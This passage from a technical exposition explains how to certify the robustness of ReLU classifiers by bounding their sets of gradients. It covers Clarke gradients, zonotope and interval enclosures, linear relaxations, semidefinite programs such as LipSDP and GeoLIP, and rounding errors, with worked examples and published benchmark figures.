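This region is the true safe region shifted left by 1. The gradient set includes the slope of 2 that the first ReLU adds when it is on, but not the condition that x₁ must exceed 1 for it to turn on. The longest gradient, (2, 1), has length 2.236, so the constant certificate has l2 radius 1/2.236 = 0.447. The set certificate extends without limit to the left and downwards, but the largest l2 ball centered at the origin that fits inside it also has radius 0.447, because the line 2δ₁ + δ₂ = 1 is that far from the origin.

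Larger networks have far fewer than 2ⁿ patterns. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports that the number is typically far below its theoretical maximum, both at initialisation and throughout training. Different patterns can also have the same gradient, for instance if they differ only in a unit that feeds only into units that are off. Listing the patterns is still rarely practical. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, call enumeration prohibitive and estimate the number of linear pieces by sampling patterns.

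### Perturbations that run along a kink

The proof that the gradients in S bound the change in h relies on integrating the gradient along the line from x to x + δ. This integral may not exist for a ReLU network. For example, x₂ stays at 0 on the line from the origin to (2, 0), and the second unit switches at x₂ = 0, so h has no gradient anywhere on that line.

Shifting the path slightly solves the problem. The kinks of a ReLU network lie on finitely many flat pieces, each with one dimension fewer than the input space. Almost any small shift u moves the path off the pieces that run parallel to it, and it crosses each of the others at most once. The integral along the shifted path therefore exists, and gives

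h(x + u + δ) − h(x + u) ≤ ρ_S(δ),

where S contains only gradients from the interiors of the linear regions. Now let u shrink to zero. Because h is continuous, the inequality also holds for the original path. Jordan and Dimakis use a similar step for Lipschitz functions in general, which are differentiable almost everywhere. They replace a point that may lack a gradient with a nearby point that has one.

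The Clarke gradient assigns a set of vectors to the kink. At a point x, it is the convex hull of all limits of gradients along sequences that converge to x through points where the function is differentiable. For ReLU at 0, the limits are 0 and 1, so the Clarke gradient is the interval [0, 1]. In the example, it is the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1) at the origin and the rectangle at (1, 0), where both units switch. Inside a linear region, it contains only the ordinary gradient.

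With this definition, the mean value theorem extends to functions with kinks. Lebourg's version holds for any function f that is Lipschitz on an open set containing the segment from x to x + δ. Some point z strictly between the two ends has a Clarke gradient s with

f(x + δ) − f(x) = s·δ.

h rises by 2 on the path from the origin to (2, 0), so the first coordinate of s must be 1. No linear region has a gradient with first coordinate 1, but the Clarke gradient at (1, 0) contains (1, t) for every t between 0 and 1.

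If S contains the Clarke gradients along the path, the theorem gives the bound ρ_S(δ) in one step. Including them doesn't shrink the certified region, because every Clarke gradient of a ReLU network is a weighted average of gradients from adjoining linear regions and so already lies in the hull.

### The chain rule at a kink

Software computes gradients by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule one layer at a time, starting from the output. At a kink this requires a value for the slope of ReLU at 0, and PyTorch uses 0. Jordan and Dimakis show that the result need not be a Clarke gradient. Their example writes the identity function as

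I(x) = 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

This function has slope 1 everywhere, but backpropagation at x = 0 returns 2. If each of the two units may take any slope from 0 to 1, the chain rule returns every value from 0 to 2.

Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) emphasise in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* that Clarke's chain rule guarantees only an inclusion. The Clarke gradient of a composite function lies in the closed convex hull of the vectors that the chain rule produces from the Clarke gradients of its parts. A set built layer by layer, with the full interval [0, 1] at each kink, therefore contains the true set and gives a sound certificate, but it may be too large. With a margin of 1, the interval [0, 2] certifies increases in x only up to 0.5, while the true slope of 1 certifies increases up to 1.

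Jordan and Dimakis give a condition under which the two sets coincide. The kernel of a unit is the set of inputs at which its ReLU receives exactly 0. A network with d inputs is in general position if any k kernels intersect only in finitely many flat pieces of dimension d − k, or not at all. With two inputs, for example, two kernels may cross at isolated points, but three may not meet. In such a network, an input that lies on exactly k kernels touches 2ᵏ linear regions, so every on-off combination of those k units occurs nearby. Each combination of slopes 0 and 1 that the chain rule can use therefore gives the gradient of one of these regions, and intermediate slopes give averages of those gradients.

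The identity example violates the condition because both kernels are the single point 0. That point borders only two regions, and one unit is on in each. A slope of 2 would require both units to be off, and a slope of 0 would require both to be on.

Jordan and Dimakis also prove that almost every choice of weights and biases puts a network in general position. Their proof relies on adjusting each unit's bias separately, so it does not directly cover convolutional networks, whose units share biases.

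General position makes the chain rule exact, but it doesn't necessarily make the gradient set smaller. Replacing the last term of the identity example with ReLU(−x − 0.001) makes the two kernels distinct and puts the network in general position. Between −0.001 and 0 both units are off, so the function actually has slope 2 there. The replacement changes each output by at most 0.001, but it doubles the global Lipschitz constant and halves the constant certificate.

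### The largest gradient is hard to approximate

One backward pass gives the gradient for a known pattern, but it is hard to find which of the patterns that occur has the largest gradient. Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, and Jordan and Dimakis prove that even a rough approximation is hard for l1 and l-infinity perturbations. Their result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which states that 3SAT, a standard problem in logic, cannot be solved in subexponential time. If the hypothesis holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of d^(1−c) for a network with d inputs, for any constant c > 0, which excludes a guarantee within a factor of √d, for example.

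The proof encodes the problem of finding a graph's largest independent set, which is the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. The network has one input for each vertex, which it first clips to the range from −1 to 1. A later unit for each vertex switches on only if that vertex's input is close to 1 and all its neighbours' inputs are close to −1, so the units of two neighbouring vertices cannot be on together. The final weights let each unit that is on add 1 to the l1 norm of the gradient, and the largest norm equals the size of the largest independent set. For three vertices in a row, the largest norm is 2, attained when the two end inputs are near 1 and the middle input is near −1.

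Certification requires proving that no gradient exceeds a given size. Jordan and Dimakis note that this problem is coNP-complete, so every true claim of this kind has a short proof only if NP equals coNP. The claim that some gradient does exceed that size can be proved by giving an input where it occurs.

Evaluating the exact support function ρ_S is also intractable in the worst case, even at one perturbation. For l1 perturbations, the Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute value of any partial derivative, which is the largest value of ρ_S over the 2d perturbations with a single nonzero coordinate of 1 or −1. A polynomial-time algorithm for ρ_S(δ) would give the constant in 2d calls, which the hardness result rules out. Practical certificates replace S with an enclosure, a larger set that takes less work to compute.

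### One hidden layer and the zonotope

For a network with one hidden layer, the formula for the gradient gives an enclosure directly. Write the score difference as

h(x) = b₀ + a₁ ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙ ReLU(wₙ·x + bₙ).

Unit i adds vᵢ = aᵢwᵢ to the gradient when it is on and nothing when it is off, so every gradient is the sum of some of the vᵢ. Now treat the units as independent, and let each one contribute any fraction of its vector:

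Z = {λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ : each λᵢ between 0 and 1}.

This set is the Minkowski sum of the segments from 0 to each vᵢ, which makes it a zonotope, with its centre at half the sum of all the vᵢ. To maximise the inner product with δ, set λᵢ to 1 if vᵢ·δ is positive and to 0 otherwise. The support function is therefore

ρ_Z(δ) = max(0, v₁·δ) + … + max(0, vₙ·δ),

which takes n inner products to compute instead of up to 2ⁿ. In the two-unit example v₁ = (2, 0) and v₂ = (0, 1), so Z is the rectangle found above and the formula gives 2 max(0, δ₁) + max(0, δ₂).

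Z can be larger than the hull of the true gradients, because some patterns may never occur. Consider the ramp

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is constant elsewhere. Its units contribute 1 and −1, so Z is the interval [−1, 1]. A slope of −1 would require the second unit to be on while the first is off, but the second is on only for x > 1 and the first is off only for x < 0. The true slopes are 0 and 1. Moving left can never raise g, yet the certificate computed from Z still limits how far left the input may move.

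Every pattern occurs if and only if the weight vectors wᵢ are linearly independent. If they are, the equations wᵢ·x + bᵢ = ±1 have a solution for any choice of signs. If they aren't, some combination c₁w₁ + … + cₙwₙ is zero with at least one cᵢ nonzero. Then c₁(w₁·x + b₁) + … + cₙ(wₙ·x + bₙ) has the same value at every x, which excludes at least one pattern of signs. A layer with more units than inputs therefore lacks some patterns. With two inputs, 60 units divide the plane into at most 1,831 regions, each with one pattern, out of about 10¹⁸ conceivable patterns.

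A missing pattern matters only if a corner of Z depends on it. If all the output weights aᵢ are positive, no corner depends on a missing pattern. The corner of Z farthest in a direction δ is then the sum of those vᵢ for which wᵢ·δ is positive. The units with positive wᵢ·δ are exactly the ones that are on at the input tδ when t is very large, so the network has this gradient there. If all the output weights are negative, the same argument works at −tδ. In both cases Z is exactly the hull of the gradient set. But the output weights of a score difference are differences between two rows of a weight matrix, so they usually have both signs.

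This formula doesn't apply directly to deeper networks, because an early unit's effective output weight depends on which later units are on, so the gradient contains products of switches.

### Restricting the inputs to a neighbourhood

In the two-unit example, the gradients (2, 0) and (2, 1) occur only where x₁ > 1. We can exclude them by using S_P, the set of gradients at points in a neighbourhood P of the input. If P is the half-plane x₁ < 1, S_P contains only (0, 0) and (0, 1), and its support function is max(0, δ₂).

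This stays below the margin for δ₂ < 1. The perturbation must also keep the input in P, as Petrov and colleagues note, so the certified region is δ₁ < 1 and δ₂ < 1. The largest l2 ball inside it has radius 1, the true distance to the decision boundary. Without the restriction to P, the certificate would be unsound because it would include (2, 0), where h = 1 and the network picks the rival class.

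The ramp g shows why P must be convex. Its slope is 0 on the two intervals (−1, 0) and (1, 2), but g equals 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Jordan and Dimakis state that, for any open set, the local Lipschitz constant equals the largest dual norm of a Clarke gradient, but their proof integrates along a segment and so requires the set to be convex.

P should also be open if S_P includes Clarke gradients, because the Clarke gradient at a boundary point also depends on points outside P. Zhou and colleagues consider ReLU on the closed interval [−1, 0], where it is constant but its Clarke gradient at 0 is [0, 1]. Similarly, the closed half-plane x₁ ≤ 1 would bring back the gradients (2, 0) and (2, 1).

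In a network with one hidden layer, unit i cannot switch inside a ball of radius R around x if |wᵢ·x + bᵢ| is at least R times the dual norm of wᵢ. In the support function of the zonotope, a unit that stays on contributes vᵢ·δ, one that stays off contributes nothing, and one that may switch still contributes max(0, vᵢ·δ). If no unit can switch, h is linear on P and the certificate covers every safe perturbation in P.

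Some architectures make this restriction more effective. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes a method that caps each ReLU's output at a trainable level, which tightens the local Lipschitz bound. A capped unit has slope 0 when its input is below 0 or above the cap, so more units can contribute nothing to the gradient throughout the neighbourhood.

The table compares the certificates for the two-unit example. The last three columns show how large a perturbation in each direction can be before the certificate stops covering it.

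| Certificate | Largest l2 ball | Along (1, 0) | Along (0, 1) | Along (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global constant | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 |
| Global set | 0.447 | 0.5 | 1 | unlimited |
| Local set, P the unit l2 ball | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Local set, P the half-plane x₁ < 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | unlimited |
| True safe region | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | unlimited |

The increase in radius comes entirely from restricting the inputs, since a local Lipschitz constant on the unit ball is also 1 and certifies the same ball. When P is the half-plane, the gradient set also certifies the unlimited range to the left.

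No choice of P certifies the safe perturbation (1.4, 0). Any neighbourhood that contains this point also contains inputs where the first unit is on, so S_P includes a gradient whose first coordinate is 2. The bound on the rise in h is therefore at least 2 × 1.4 = 2.8, although h rises by only 0.8. The bound is loose because the support function applies the steepest slope to the whole path, while h has that slope only after x₁ passes 1.

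### Choosing the size of the neighbourhood

In the example, let P be the open l2 ball of radius R around the origin. For R up to 1, the certificate covers all of P. When R exceeds 1, P includes inputs with x₁ > 1 on both sides of x₂ = 0, so the gradient set again contains all four gradients and the certified radius falls from 1 to 0.447.

Bisection finds the best radius. Let L(R) be the largest dual norm of any gradient in the ball of radius R. Within that ball, the support function of S_P stays below R·L(R), so the certificate covers the whole ball if

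R·L(R) ≤ r.

As R grows, the ball takes in more gradients, so L(R) never decreases and R·L(R) always increases. The condition therefore holds up to some threshold and fails beyond it. Bisection can locate this threshold, starting with the interval from 0 to the size of any known adversarial perturbation. Each step tests the midpoint and keeps the upper half of the interval if the condition holds there, or the lower half if it fails.

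In the example, (0, 3) is an adversarial perturbation, so the search can start with the interval from 0 to 3. The balls of radius 1.5, 1.125 and 1.031 fail, while those of radius 0.75, 0.938 and 0.984 pass. After six tests, the certified radius is 0.984, and the true distance is 1.

A ball that fails at radius R still certifies the smaller radius r/L(R). This smaller ball lies inside the first one, so its gradients are no larger and it passes the test itself. No failed ball can therefore certify more than the threshold. If L(R) is exact, bisection finds the largest radius that the method can certify with any ball centred on x. If only an upper bound on L(R) is available, every pass is still a proof, but the search may stop at a smaller radius.

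*Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) uses a similar condition for one fixed radius ε. A local Lipschitz constant can replace the global one if the radius computed from the local constant is at least ε. The paper proposes estimating the local constant with an algorithm derived from PGD, a gradient-based attack, but this estimate provides no more of a guarantee than the CLEVER score.

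When a whole ball passes the test, the certified region is that ball, and the shape of S_P cannot enlarge it. Other choices of P can certify more points, and since each neighbourhood gives a separate proof, the union of their certified regions is also certified. In the example, the unit ball covers (0.9, 0), and the global set covers (−100, 0.9). The half-plane x₁ < 1 covers both, but finding it requires knowing which unit to keep inactive, and a large network has a great many such choices.

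## Computing a set that contains every gradient

The zonotope formula above applies only to networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, the usual method is to run backpropagation layer by layer on a set of vectors instead of a single vector. Methods differ mainly in the kind of set they store.

### Two passes through the network

A small network with two hidden layers shows the steps. Its score difference is

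h(x) = ReLU(q₁) + ReLU(q₂) − 1,

with q₁ = u₁ + u₂ − 4 and q₂ = u₁ − u₂ − 4 in the second hidden layer, and u₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 3) and u₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) in the first. At the origin h = −1, so the margin is 1. Let the neighbourhood P be the open l-infinity ball of radius 1 around the origin.

The forward pass bounds the input to each ReLU over all of P. The sum x₁ + x₂ + 3 stays between 1 and 5, so the first unit is always on. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so the unit that computes u₂ may be on or off. With u₁ between 1 and 5 and u₂ between 0 and 2, q₁ lies between −3 and 3 and q₂ between −5 and 1, so both second-layer units may also be on or off. These bounds are valid but not tight, since q₁ never exceeds 1 in P.

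Each bound limits the slope of an activation. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input stays positive, slope 0 if it stays negative, and any slope from 0 to 1 if its input can be zero. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) gives similar ranges for smooth activations. The sigmoid's slope, for example, peaks at 0 and decreases on both sides, so its minimum and maximum over an interval lie at the endpoints or at 0.

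The backward pass starts from the final weights, here (1, 1). At each hidden layer it multiplies every coordinate by the range of slopes for that unit and then applies the transposed weight matrix. If each step returns a set that contains all the vectors the step could produce, the last set contains every gradient in P. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2021) proves this by induction for any choice of sets. Using the full range from 0 to 1 at a kink also covers the Clarke gradients, for the reason given in the previous section.

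A classifier with K classes needs one forward pass, because the hidden layers are the same for every rival class, and K − 1 backward passes, because the final weights of h change with the rival.

### Intervals

The simplest set to store is a box, which has a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate. If a coordinate lies between L and U, multiplying it by a slope from 0 to 1 gives a number between min(L, 0) and max(U, 0). If a box has centre c and a vector of half-widths w, the new box after applying a matrix A has centre Ac and half-widths |A|w, where |A| contains the absolute values of the entries of A.

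In the example, the uncertain second-layer slopes turn (1, 1) into a box whose coordinates y₁ and y₂ both run from 0 to 1. The transposed weights of that layer map (y₁, y₂) to (y₁ + y₂, y₁ − y₂), so the new coordinates run from 0 to 2 and from −1 to 1. The uncertain first-layer unit then multiplies the second coordinate by a slope from 0 to 1, which leaves its bounds unchanged. The first-layer weights apply the same map, so the bounds on both gradient entries are −1 and 3. The true gradients in P are only (0, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 2), so both entries stay between 0 and 2.

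The extra width comes from the matrix steps. After the first one, the first coordinate can equal 2 only if y₁ and y₂ are both 1, and then the second coordinate is 0. The box bounds each coordinate separately, so it also includes the vector (2, 1), which the next matrix turns into (3, 1).

Fast-Lip, a method from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), works this way. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) summarises its gradient computation as interval arithmetic combined with the chain rule. Each layer takes about as much computation as the matrix products of an ordinary forward pass. But the intervals' extra width accumulates with depth, and Zhang and colleagues report that Fast-Lip produces non-trivial robustness bounds only for networks with fewer than four layers.

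Their own method, RecurJac, still returns a box but avoids some of the intermediate boxes. Each entry of the gradient is a sum of terms, and each term is the product of a weight, a slope and an entry Y of the backward vector from the later layers. If the bounds on Y show that it cannot be negative, the term is largest when the slope takes its largest allowed value for a positive weight, or its smallest for a negative weight. RecurJac fixes the slope at that value and absorbs the unit into the neighbouring weight matrix. It then applies the same procedure to the resulting shallower network. Only units for which neither the slope nor the sign of Y is known need an interval at that step.

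If both first-layer units in the example were always on, RecurJac could multiply the two weight matrices into one that doubles each coordinate, and would find the exact bounds of 0 and 2. Step-by-step intervals would still give −1 and 3. RecurJac takes at most H times as long as Fast-Lip for a network of depth H, and its local Lipschitz constants are up to two orders of magnitude smaller. It works with any activation function whose slope stays between 0 and some fixed positive number.

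### Zonotopes

Jordan and Dimakis's method, ZLip, stores a zonotope instead of a box. It represents the zonotope by a centre c and a matrix E whose columns are the generators. The zonotope is the set of vectors c + Ey with every entry of y between −1 and 1, so each generator is half of one of the line segments in the Minkowski sum. A matrix A maps this set exactly to the zonotope with centre Ac and generators AE. The matrix steps therefore add no extra width, although they caused all of it in the interval example.

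Multiplication by uncertain slopes is harder, because its result is usually not a zonotope. ZLip multiplies each coordinate by one fixed number and covers the remaining error with a box, which it adds as a Minkowski sum. For an uncertain ReLU the fixed number can be ½. If the coordinate is z and the slope is s, then

s·z = z/2 + (s − ½)z.

Since s − ½ lies between −½ and ½, the last term is at most half the largest absolute value of z in magnitude. The step therefore halves the coordinate and adds one generator of that length, parallel to the coordinate's axis. To show that no smaller residual box would suffice, Jordan and Dimakis plot all possible pairs (z, sz) in the plane and find the smallest-area parallelogram with two vertical sides that contains them.

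In the example, the second-layer slopes turn (1, 1) into a zonotope with centre (½, ½) and generators (½, 0) and (0, ½). The transposed weights move the centre to (1, 0) and the generators to (½, ½) and (½, −½). The second coordinate ranges from −1 to 1, so the uncertain first-layer unit halves that coordinate in the centre and generators and adds the generator (0, ½). Multiplying by the last matrix gives centre (1, 1) and generators (¾, ¼), (¼, ¾) and (½, −½), so each gradient entry lies between −0.5 and 2.5.

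The certified region follows directly from c and E. The support function again has a closed form, to which each generator contributes the absolute value of its inner product with δ:

ρ(δ) = c·δ + ‖Eᵀδ‖₁,

and the certificate covers every δ that keeps the input in P and satisfies

c·δ + ‖Eᵀδ‖₁ < r.

The term c·δ changes sign when δ does, so the region can extend farther in one direction than in the opposite direction. Testing a perturbation takes one matrix-vector product. For an MNIST network with 784 inputs and 600 hidden units, E has at most 600 columns, or about 470,000 entries, regardless of how many activation patterns the network has.

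The table gives the support function of each enclosure in four directions. With a margin of 1, a certificate extends along a direction for 1 divided by the value shown, measured in steps, or to the edge of P, whichever comes first.

| Gradient set | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradients in P | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Zonotope | 2.5 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Intervals | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

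Along (1, 0), for example, the zonotope certifies perturbations up to length 0.4 and the intervals up to 0.33. Along (−1, −1), the zonotope certifies perturbations up to the edge of P, and the intervals certify them up to half that distance.

The zonotope is loose along (−1, 1) because it contains the vector (0, 2). The network would have this gradient only if the second unit of the second layer were on while the first was off, which cannot happen because q₁ is never smaller than q₂. The backward pass includes the vector because it treats the units as independent, as the one-layer formula does.

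A zonotope can extend outside the box from interval arithmetic. If a coordinate ranges from 0 to 2 and is multiplied by a slope between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic keeps the range at 0 to 2, but the zonotope method halves the coordinate and adds a generator of length 1, which gives a range from −1 to 2. Both sets contain the true gradients, so both support functions are valid bounds, and a certificate can use whichever is smaller at a given δ.

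ZLip needs more time and memory when more units are uncertain, since each of them adds a generator. A larger neighbourhood therefore makes it both looser and slower. Boxes also become looser, but their size in memory stays the same.

### Linear relaxations and branching

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) carries linear inequalities through the network instead of a set. The method comes from programs that bound a network's outputs. It writes the quantity to be bounded as a linear function of one layer's values, replaces those values with linear bounds in terms of the next layer's, and repeats this until only known numbers remain. For gradients, this ends at the final weights.

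The uncertain slopes again need an approximation. Suppose a backward entry z lies between L < 0 and U > 0, and the slope s can be anything from 0 to 1. The product sz lies below the line through (L, 0) and (U, U) and above the line through (L, L) and (U, 0). The propagation uses the upper line where the entry's coefficient is positive and the lower line where it is negative. Shi and colleagues derive these lines in closed form and prove that they are optimally tight. RecurJac is the special case that uses the constant bounds min(L, 0) and max(U, 0) instead of sloping lines.

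These lines can be tighter than ZLip's parallelogram because they don't have to be parallel. If L = −1 and U = 3, the possible products at z = −1 run from −1 to 0, and the two lines give exactly this range. The parallelogram has the same height everywhere, so it allows values from −2 to 1 there. In the two-layer example, the only entry that needs this step runs from −1 to 1. This makes the lines parallel, so the linear relaxation gives the same values as the zonotope in the table.

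The lines require bounds L and U for every entry at every layer, which Shi and colleagues compute by starting a separate propagation from each layer. They then tighten the result with branch and bound, a search that divides a problem into cases. They choose an uncertain unit and consider the inputs where it is on separately from those where it is off, so its slope is fixed in each case. The gradient set for P is the union of the sets for the two cases, so its support function is the maximum of their support functions.

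If we split the first-layer unit of the example in this way, the value along (1, 0) falls from 2.5 to the exact value of 2. Further splits can show that q₂ is never positive while q₁ is negative, which removes the false gradient (0, 2) and reduces the value along (−1, 1) to 0. Splitting k units can create 2ᵏ cases, so on a larger network the search stops when its time runs out, but the bound is valid at every stage. After a split, a certificate must use the larger of the two cases' values even if x belongs to only one case, because the line from x to x + δ may pass through both.

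### Reducing the set to its largest norm

All four methods were designed to compute Lipschitz constants, so their last step replaces the enclosure with the largest dual norm of any vector in it. For l-infinity perturbations, the dual norm is the l1 norm. Computing its maximum takes one sum for a box, but Jordan and Dimakis prove that it is NP-hard for a zonotope. They show that the zonotope case is equivalent to the Grothendieck problem, the problem of finding the largest l1 norm of a matrix's output when every entry of its input lies between −1 and 1.

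ZLip computes an upper bound on the l1 norm in time proportional to the number of entries in E. If a gradient entry z ranges from L < 0 to U > 0, then |z| lies on or below the straight line between its values at L and U. Replacing each |z| with its line makes the norm a linear function, and the support function gives the maximum of that function over the zonotope. In the example, each entry ranges from −0.5 to 2.5, and the line's value at z = 0 is 0.83. The resulting bound is 4.33, while the largest l1 norm in the zonotope is 4. Shi and colleagues use the same line to bound the absolute value.

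With a margin of 1, the bound of 4.33 certifies the l-infinity ball of radius 0.23. Even the exact norm would certify only a radius of 0.25. Using the zonotope directly certifies steps of 0.4 along (1, 0) and to the edge of P along (−1, −1). Taking the norm discards c·δ, the term that differs between δ and −δ, and applies the worst direction's bound to every direction.

A set certificate does not need this last step, and omitting it avoids an NP-hard problem. The linear relaxation of Shi and colleagues also becomes simpler. It can start from the inner product of the gradient with a fixed δ instead of the norm. This inner product is already linear, so it needs no linear bound on the absolute value. However, each δ then requires its own propagation, whereas a single zonotope works for every δ in the neighbourhood. The norm is still useful for reporting a certified radius.

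### Semidefinite programs return a ball

Semidefinite programs, which optimise over matrices with no negative eigenvalues, often give smaller Lipschitz constants than layer-by-layer enclosures. They do so without computing a set of gradients. LipSDP, the program of Fazlyab and colleagues, compares two arbitrary inputs. If a ReLU's input changes by Δz and its output by Δσ, then Δσ/Δz lies between 0 and 1, so

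Δσ(Δz − Δσ) ≥ 0.

LipSDP multiplies each unit's inequality by a non-negative weight λᵢ and looks for the smallest ρ for which

ρ‖Δx‖² − (Δh)² ≥ the weighted sum of Δσᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δσᵢ)

holds for all possible changes. Since the right-hand side is never negative, |Δh| is at most √ρ‖Δx‖, which makes √ρ a global Lipschitz constant in the l2 norm.

The output is one number, so the certified region is a ball. Fazlyab and colleagues note that a quadratic norm could replace the l2 norm, which would stretch the ball into an ellipsoid. The region would still be symmetric about the input, because (Δh)² is the same whether h rises or falls by a given amount.

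Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, develop a related program, GeoLIP, for l-infinity perturbations. It bounds the largest gradient norm, assuming that every combination of activations can occur. For one hidden layer, this is the largest norm in the zonotope Z from the previous section. They prove that GeoLIP overestimates this norm by a factor of at most 1.783, and that the corresponding program for l2 perturbations overestimates it by at most √(π/2), or about 1.25. They also show that the l2 program and LipSDP are duals with the same optimal value. A set certificate for a network with one hidden layer needs neither program, since the support function of Z has a closed form.

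LipSDP-Network, the variant of LipSDP that adds constraints on pairs of units, is unsound. Fazlyab and colleagues presented it as their most accurate version, but Wang and colleagues report that Pauli and others later showed it can fail to give an upper bound. LipSDP-Neuron, which uses one constraint per unit, is valid.

### Tightness and scale on trained networks

Jordan and Dimakis compared several methods on a network with two inputs and six hidden layers of 100 ReLU units, trained to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. The table gives the average Lipschitz constant for l-infinity perturbations in neighbourhoods of three sizes. The CLEVER column is an estimate from sampled gradients, not a proven bound, but Jordan and Dimakis consider it fairly accurate for networks with so few inputs.

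| Radius of neighbourhood | Fast-Lip | ZLip | CLEVER estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,820 | 298 | 295 |
| 0.1 | 12,900 | 617 | 439 |
| 1 | 31,000 | 5,810 | 904 |

ZLip's bound is close to the estimate in the smallest neighbourhood and more than six times as large in the largest one, where many more units are uncertain. In tests at radius 0.1, ZLip gave the smallest proven bounds for networks with fewer than nine hidden layers. At nine layers, LipSDP's bounds were smaller but took about a thousand times as long to compute. ZLip can also speed up LipMIP, an earlier algorithm by the same authors that finds the exact local constant of small networks by solving a mixed-integer program. Starting LipMIP from ZLip's bounds instead of intervals made it up to 100 times faster.

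The bounds are much weaker on image classifiers. Jordan and Dimakis bounded the difference between two class scores in neighbourhoods of radius 0.1 for fully connected MNIST networks with standard training.

| Hidden layers | Fast-Lip | ZLip | LipSDP | Time, ZLip | Time, LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 units | 7,360 | 5,590 | 2,940 | 0.4 s | 18 s |
| 3 of 100 units | 194,000 | 93,400 | 15,200 | 0.9 s | 263 s |
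| 6 of 100 units | 145 million | 17.7 million | failed to run | 2.1 s | failed to run |

LipSDP's constants hold for all inputs but are still smaller than the local bounds from the other two methods. Accumulated approximation can therefore loosen an enclosure more than restricting the inputs tightens it. To certify the whole ball of radius 0.1, the margin would have to exceed 0.1 times the constant, which is 559 for ZLip on the smallest network. For comparison, the unconstrained ResNet-56 described earlier had a margin of 10.2 on one image. Smaller neighbourhoods leave fewer units uncertain, and adversarial training reduces ZLip's constant for the smallest network to 142. Neither makes the method accurate on deep networks with standard training.

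The true Lipschitz constants of these three networks are unknown, so it is unclear how loose the bounds are. CLEVER's estimates are all near 10, but Jordan and Dimakis warn that CLEVER can be inaccurate with so many inputs.

ZLip was designed for generative models, which turn a short vector into an image. On eight MNIST generators, in neighbourhoods of radius 0.05, Fast-Lip's bounds were between 10 and about 47,000 times as large as ZLip's. The largest ratio was for a fully connected generator, and the ratio for DCGAN, a convolutional one, was 55. ZLip took between 0.5 and 3.5 seconds, while Fast-Lip took a few thousandths of a second.

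A further experiment tested the effect of each pass separately. On the largest fully connected generator, at radius 0.1, using boxes in both passes gave a bound about 26,000 times ZLip's. Using zonotopes only in the backward pass reduced this to about 1,360 times, and using them only in the forward pass reduced it to 27 times. Determining which units can switch, in the forward pass, therefore mattered more here than representing the gradients precisely in the backward pass. On the circle networks, the backward pass became more important as the neighbourhood grew. Jordan and Dimakis suggest that so many units can switch in a large neighbourhood that better forward bounds make little difference.

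Researchers have applied semidefinite programs to larger networks by splitting the networks into parts. Fazlyab and colleagues used LipSDP-Neuron to bound the Lipschitz constant of a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 units, or 50,000 units in total, in about 12 minutes. They split the network into subnetworks of five layers and multiplied the subnetworks' constants, which loosens the bound between subnetworks in the same way as multiplying layer norms. A network with a single hidden layer of 3,000 units took about as long without splitting.

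GeoLIP treats the network as a whole. On an MNIST network with eight layers and 64 units in each hidden layer, it returned an upper bound of 8,327 in about five and a half minutes per class, while the product of the layer norms was 82 million. The largest gradient norm among 200,000 sampled inputs was 1,131, so the true constant lies between 1,131 and 8,327. On a network with one hidden layer of 16 units, Wang and colleagues could check every combination of activations, which gave an exact maximum of 175.2. GeoLIP returned 185.2.

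Shi and colleagues report that their bounds are comparable to those of exact methods on tiny models and tighter than those of earlier relaxations on larger ones. Their method also handles convolutional networks that were too large for previous local methods. They also use it to prove monotonicity. If the lower bound on a gradient entry is positive, the output increases with that input.

All these networks are tiny next to the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt of 2026, whose built-in Lipschitz constant makes enclosing a gradient set unnecessary.

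### Rounding errors

The proofs so far assume exact real arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Rounding can invalidate a certificate by making the bound too small or by changing the network's outputs.

Rounding can make a bound too small. Between 2,048 and 4,096, half-precision arithmetic, which uses 16 bits per number, can represent only even integers. Suppose a gradient has 3,072 entries, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and all of them equal 1. If a program adds them one at a time in half precision, the sum stops growing at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back to 2,048. The true l1 norm is 3,072, so the program overstates the certified radius by 50%. Single precision, with 32 bits, has the same problem at 16,777,216.

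Outward rounding prevents this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the stored interval always contains the exact result. Zhou and colleagues compute Clarke gradients this way, using interval arithmetic whose precision can be raised as needed. They call their method fully validated because the guarantee covers the software as well as the theory. They point out that Jordan and Dimakis's methods, LipMIP and ZLip, are sound in theory but run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and they report the resulting inaccuracies.

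Zhou and colleagues also prove that their algorithm can approximate the local Lipschitz constant to any desired accuracy if the network is differentiable or is a ReLU network in general position. The algorithm is slow, and they describe validated methods as not scalable. They see the main use of such methods as providing reference values for checking faster ones. Dividing the neighbourhood into smaller boxes generally tightens interval bounds, but halving it along each of d coordinates produces 2ᵈ boxes.

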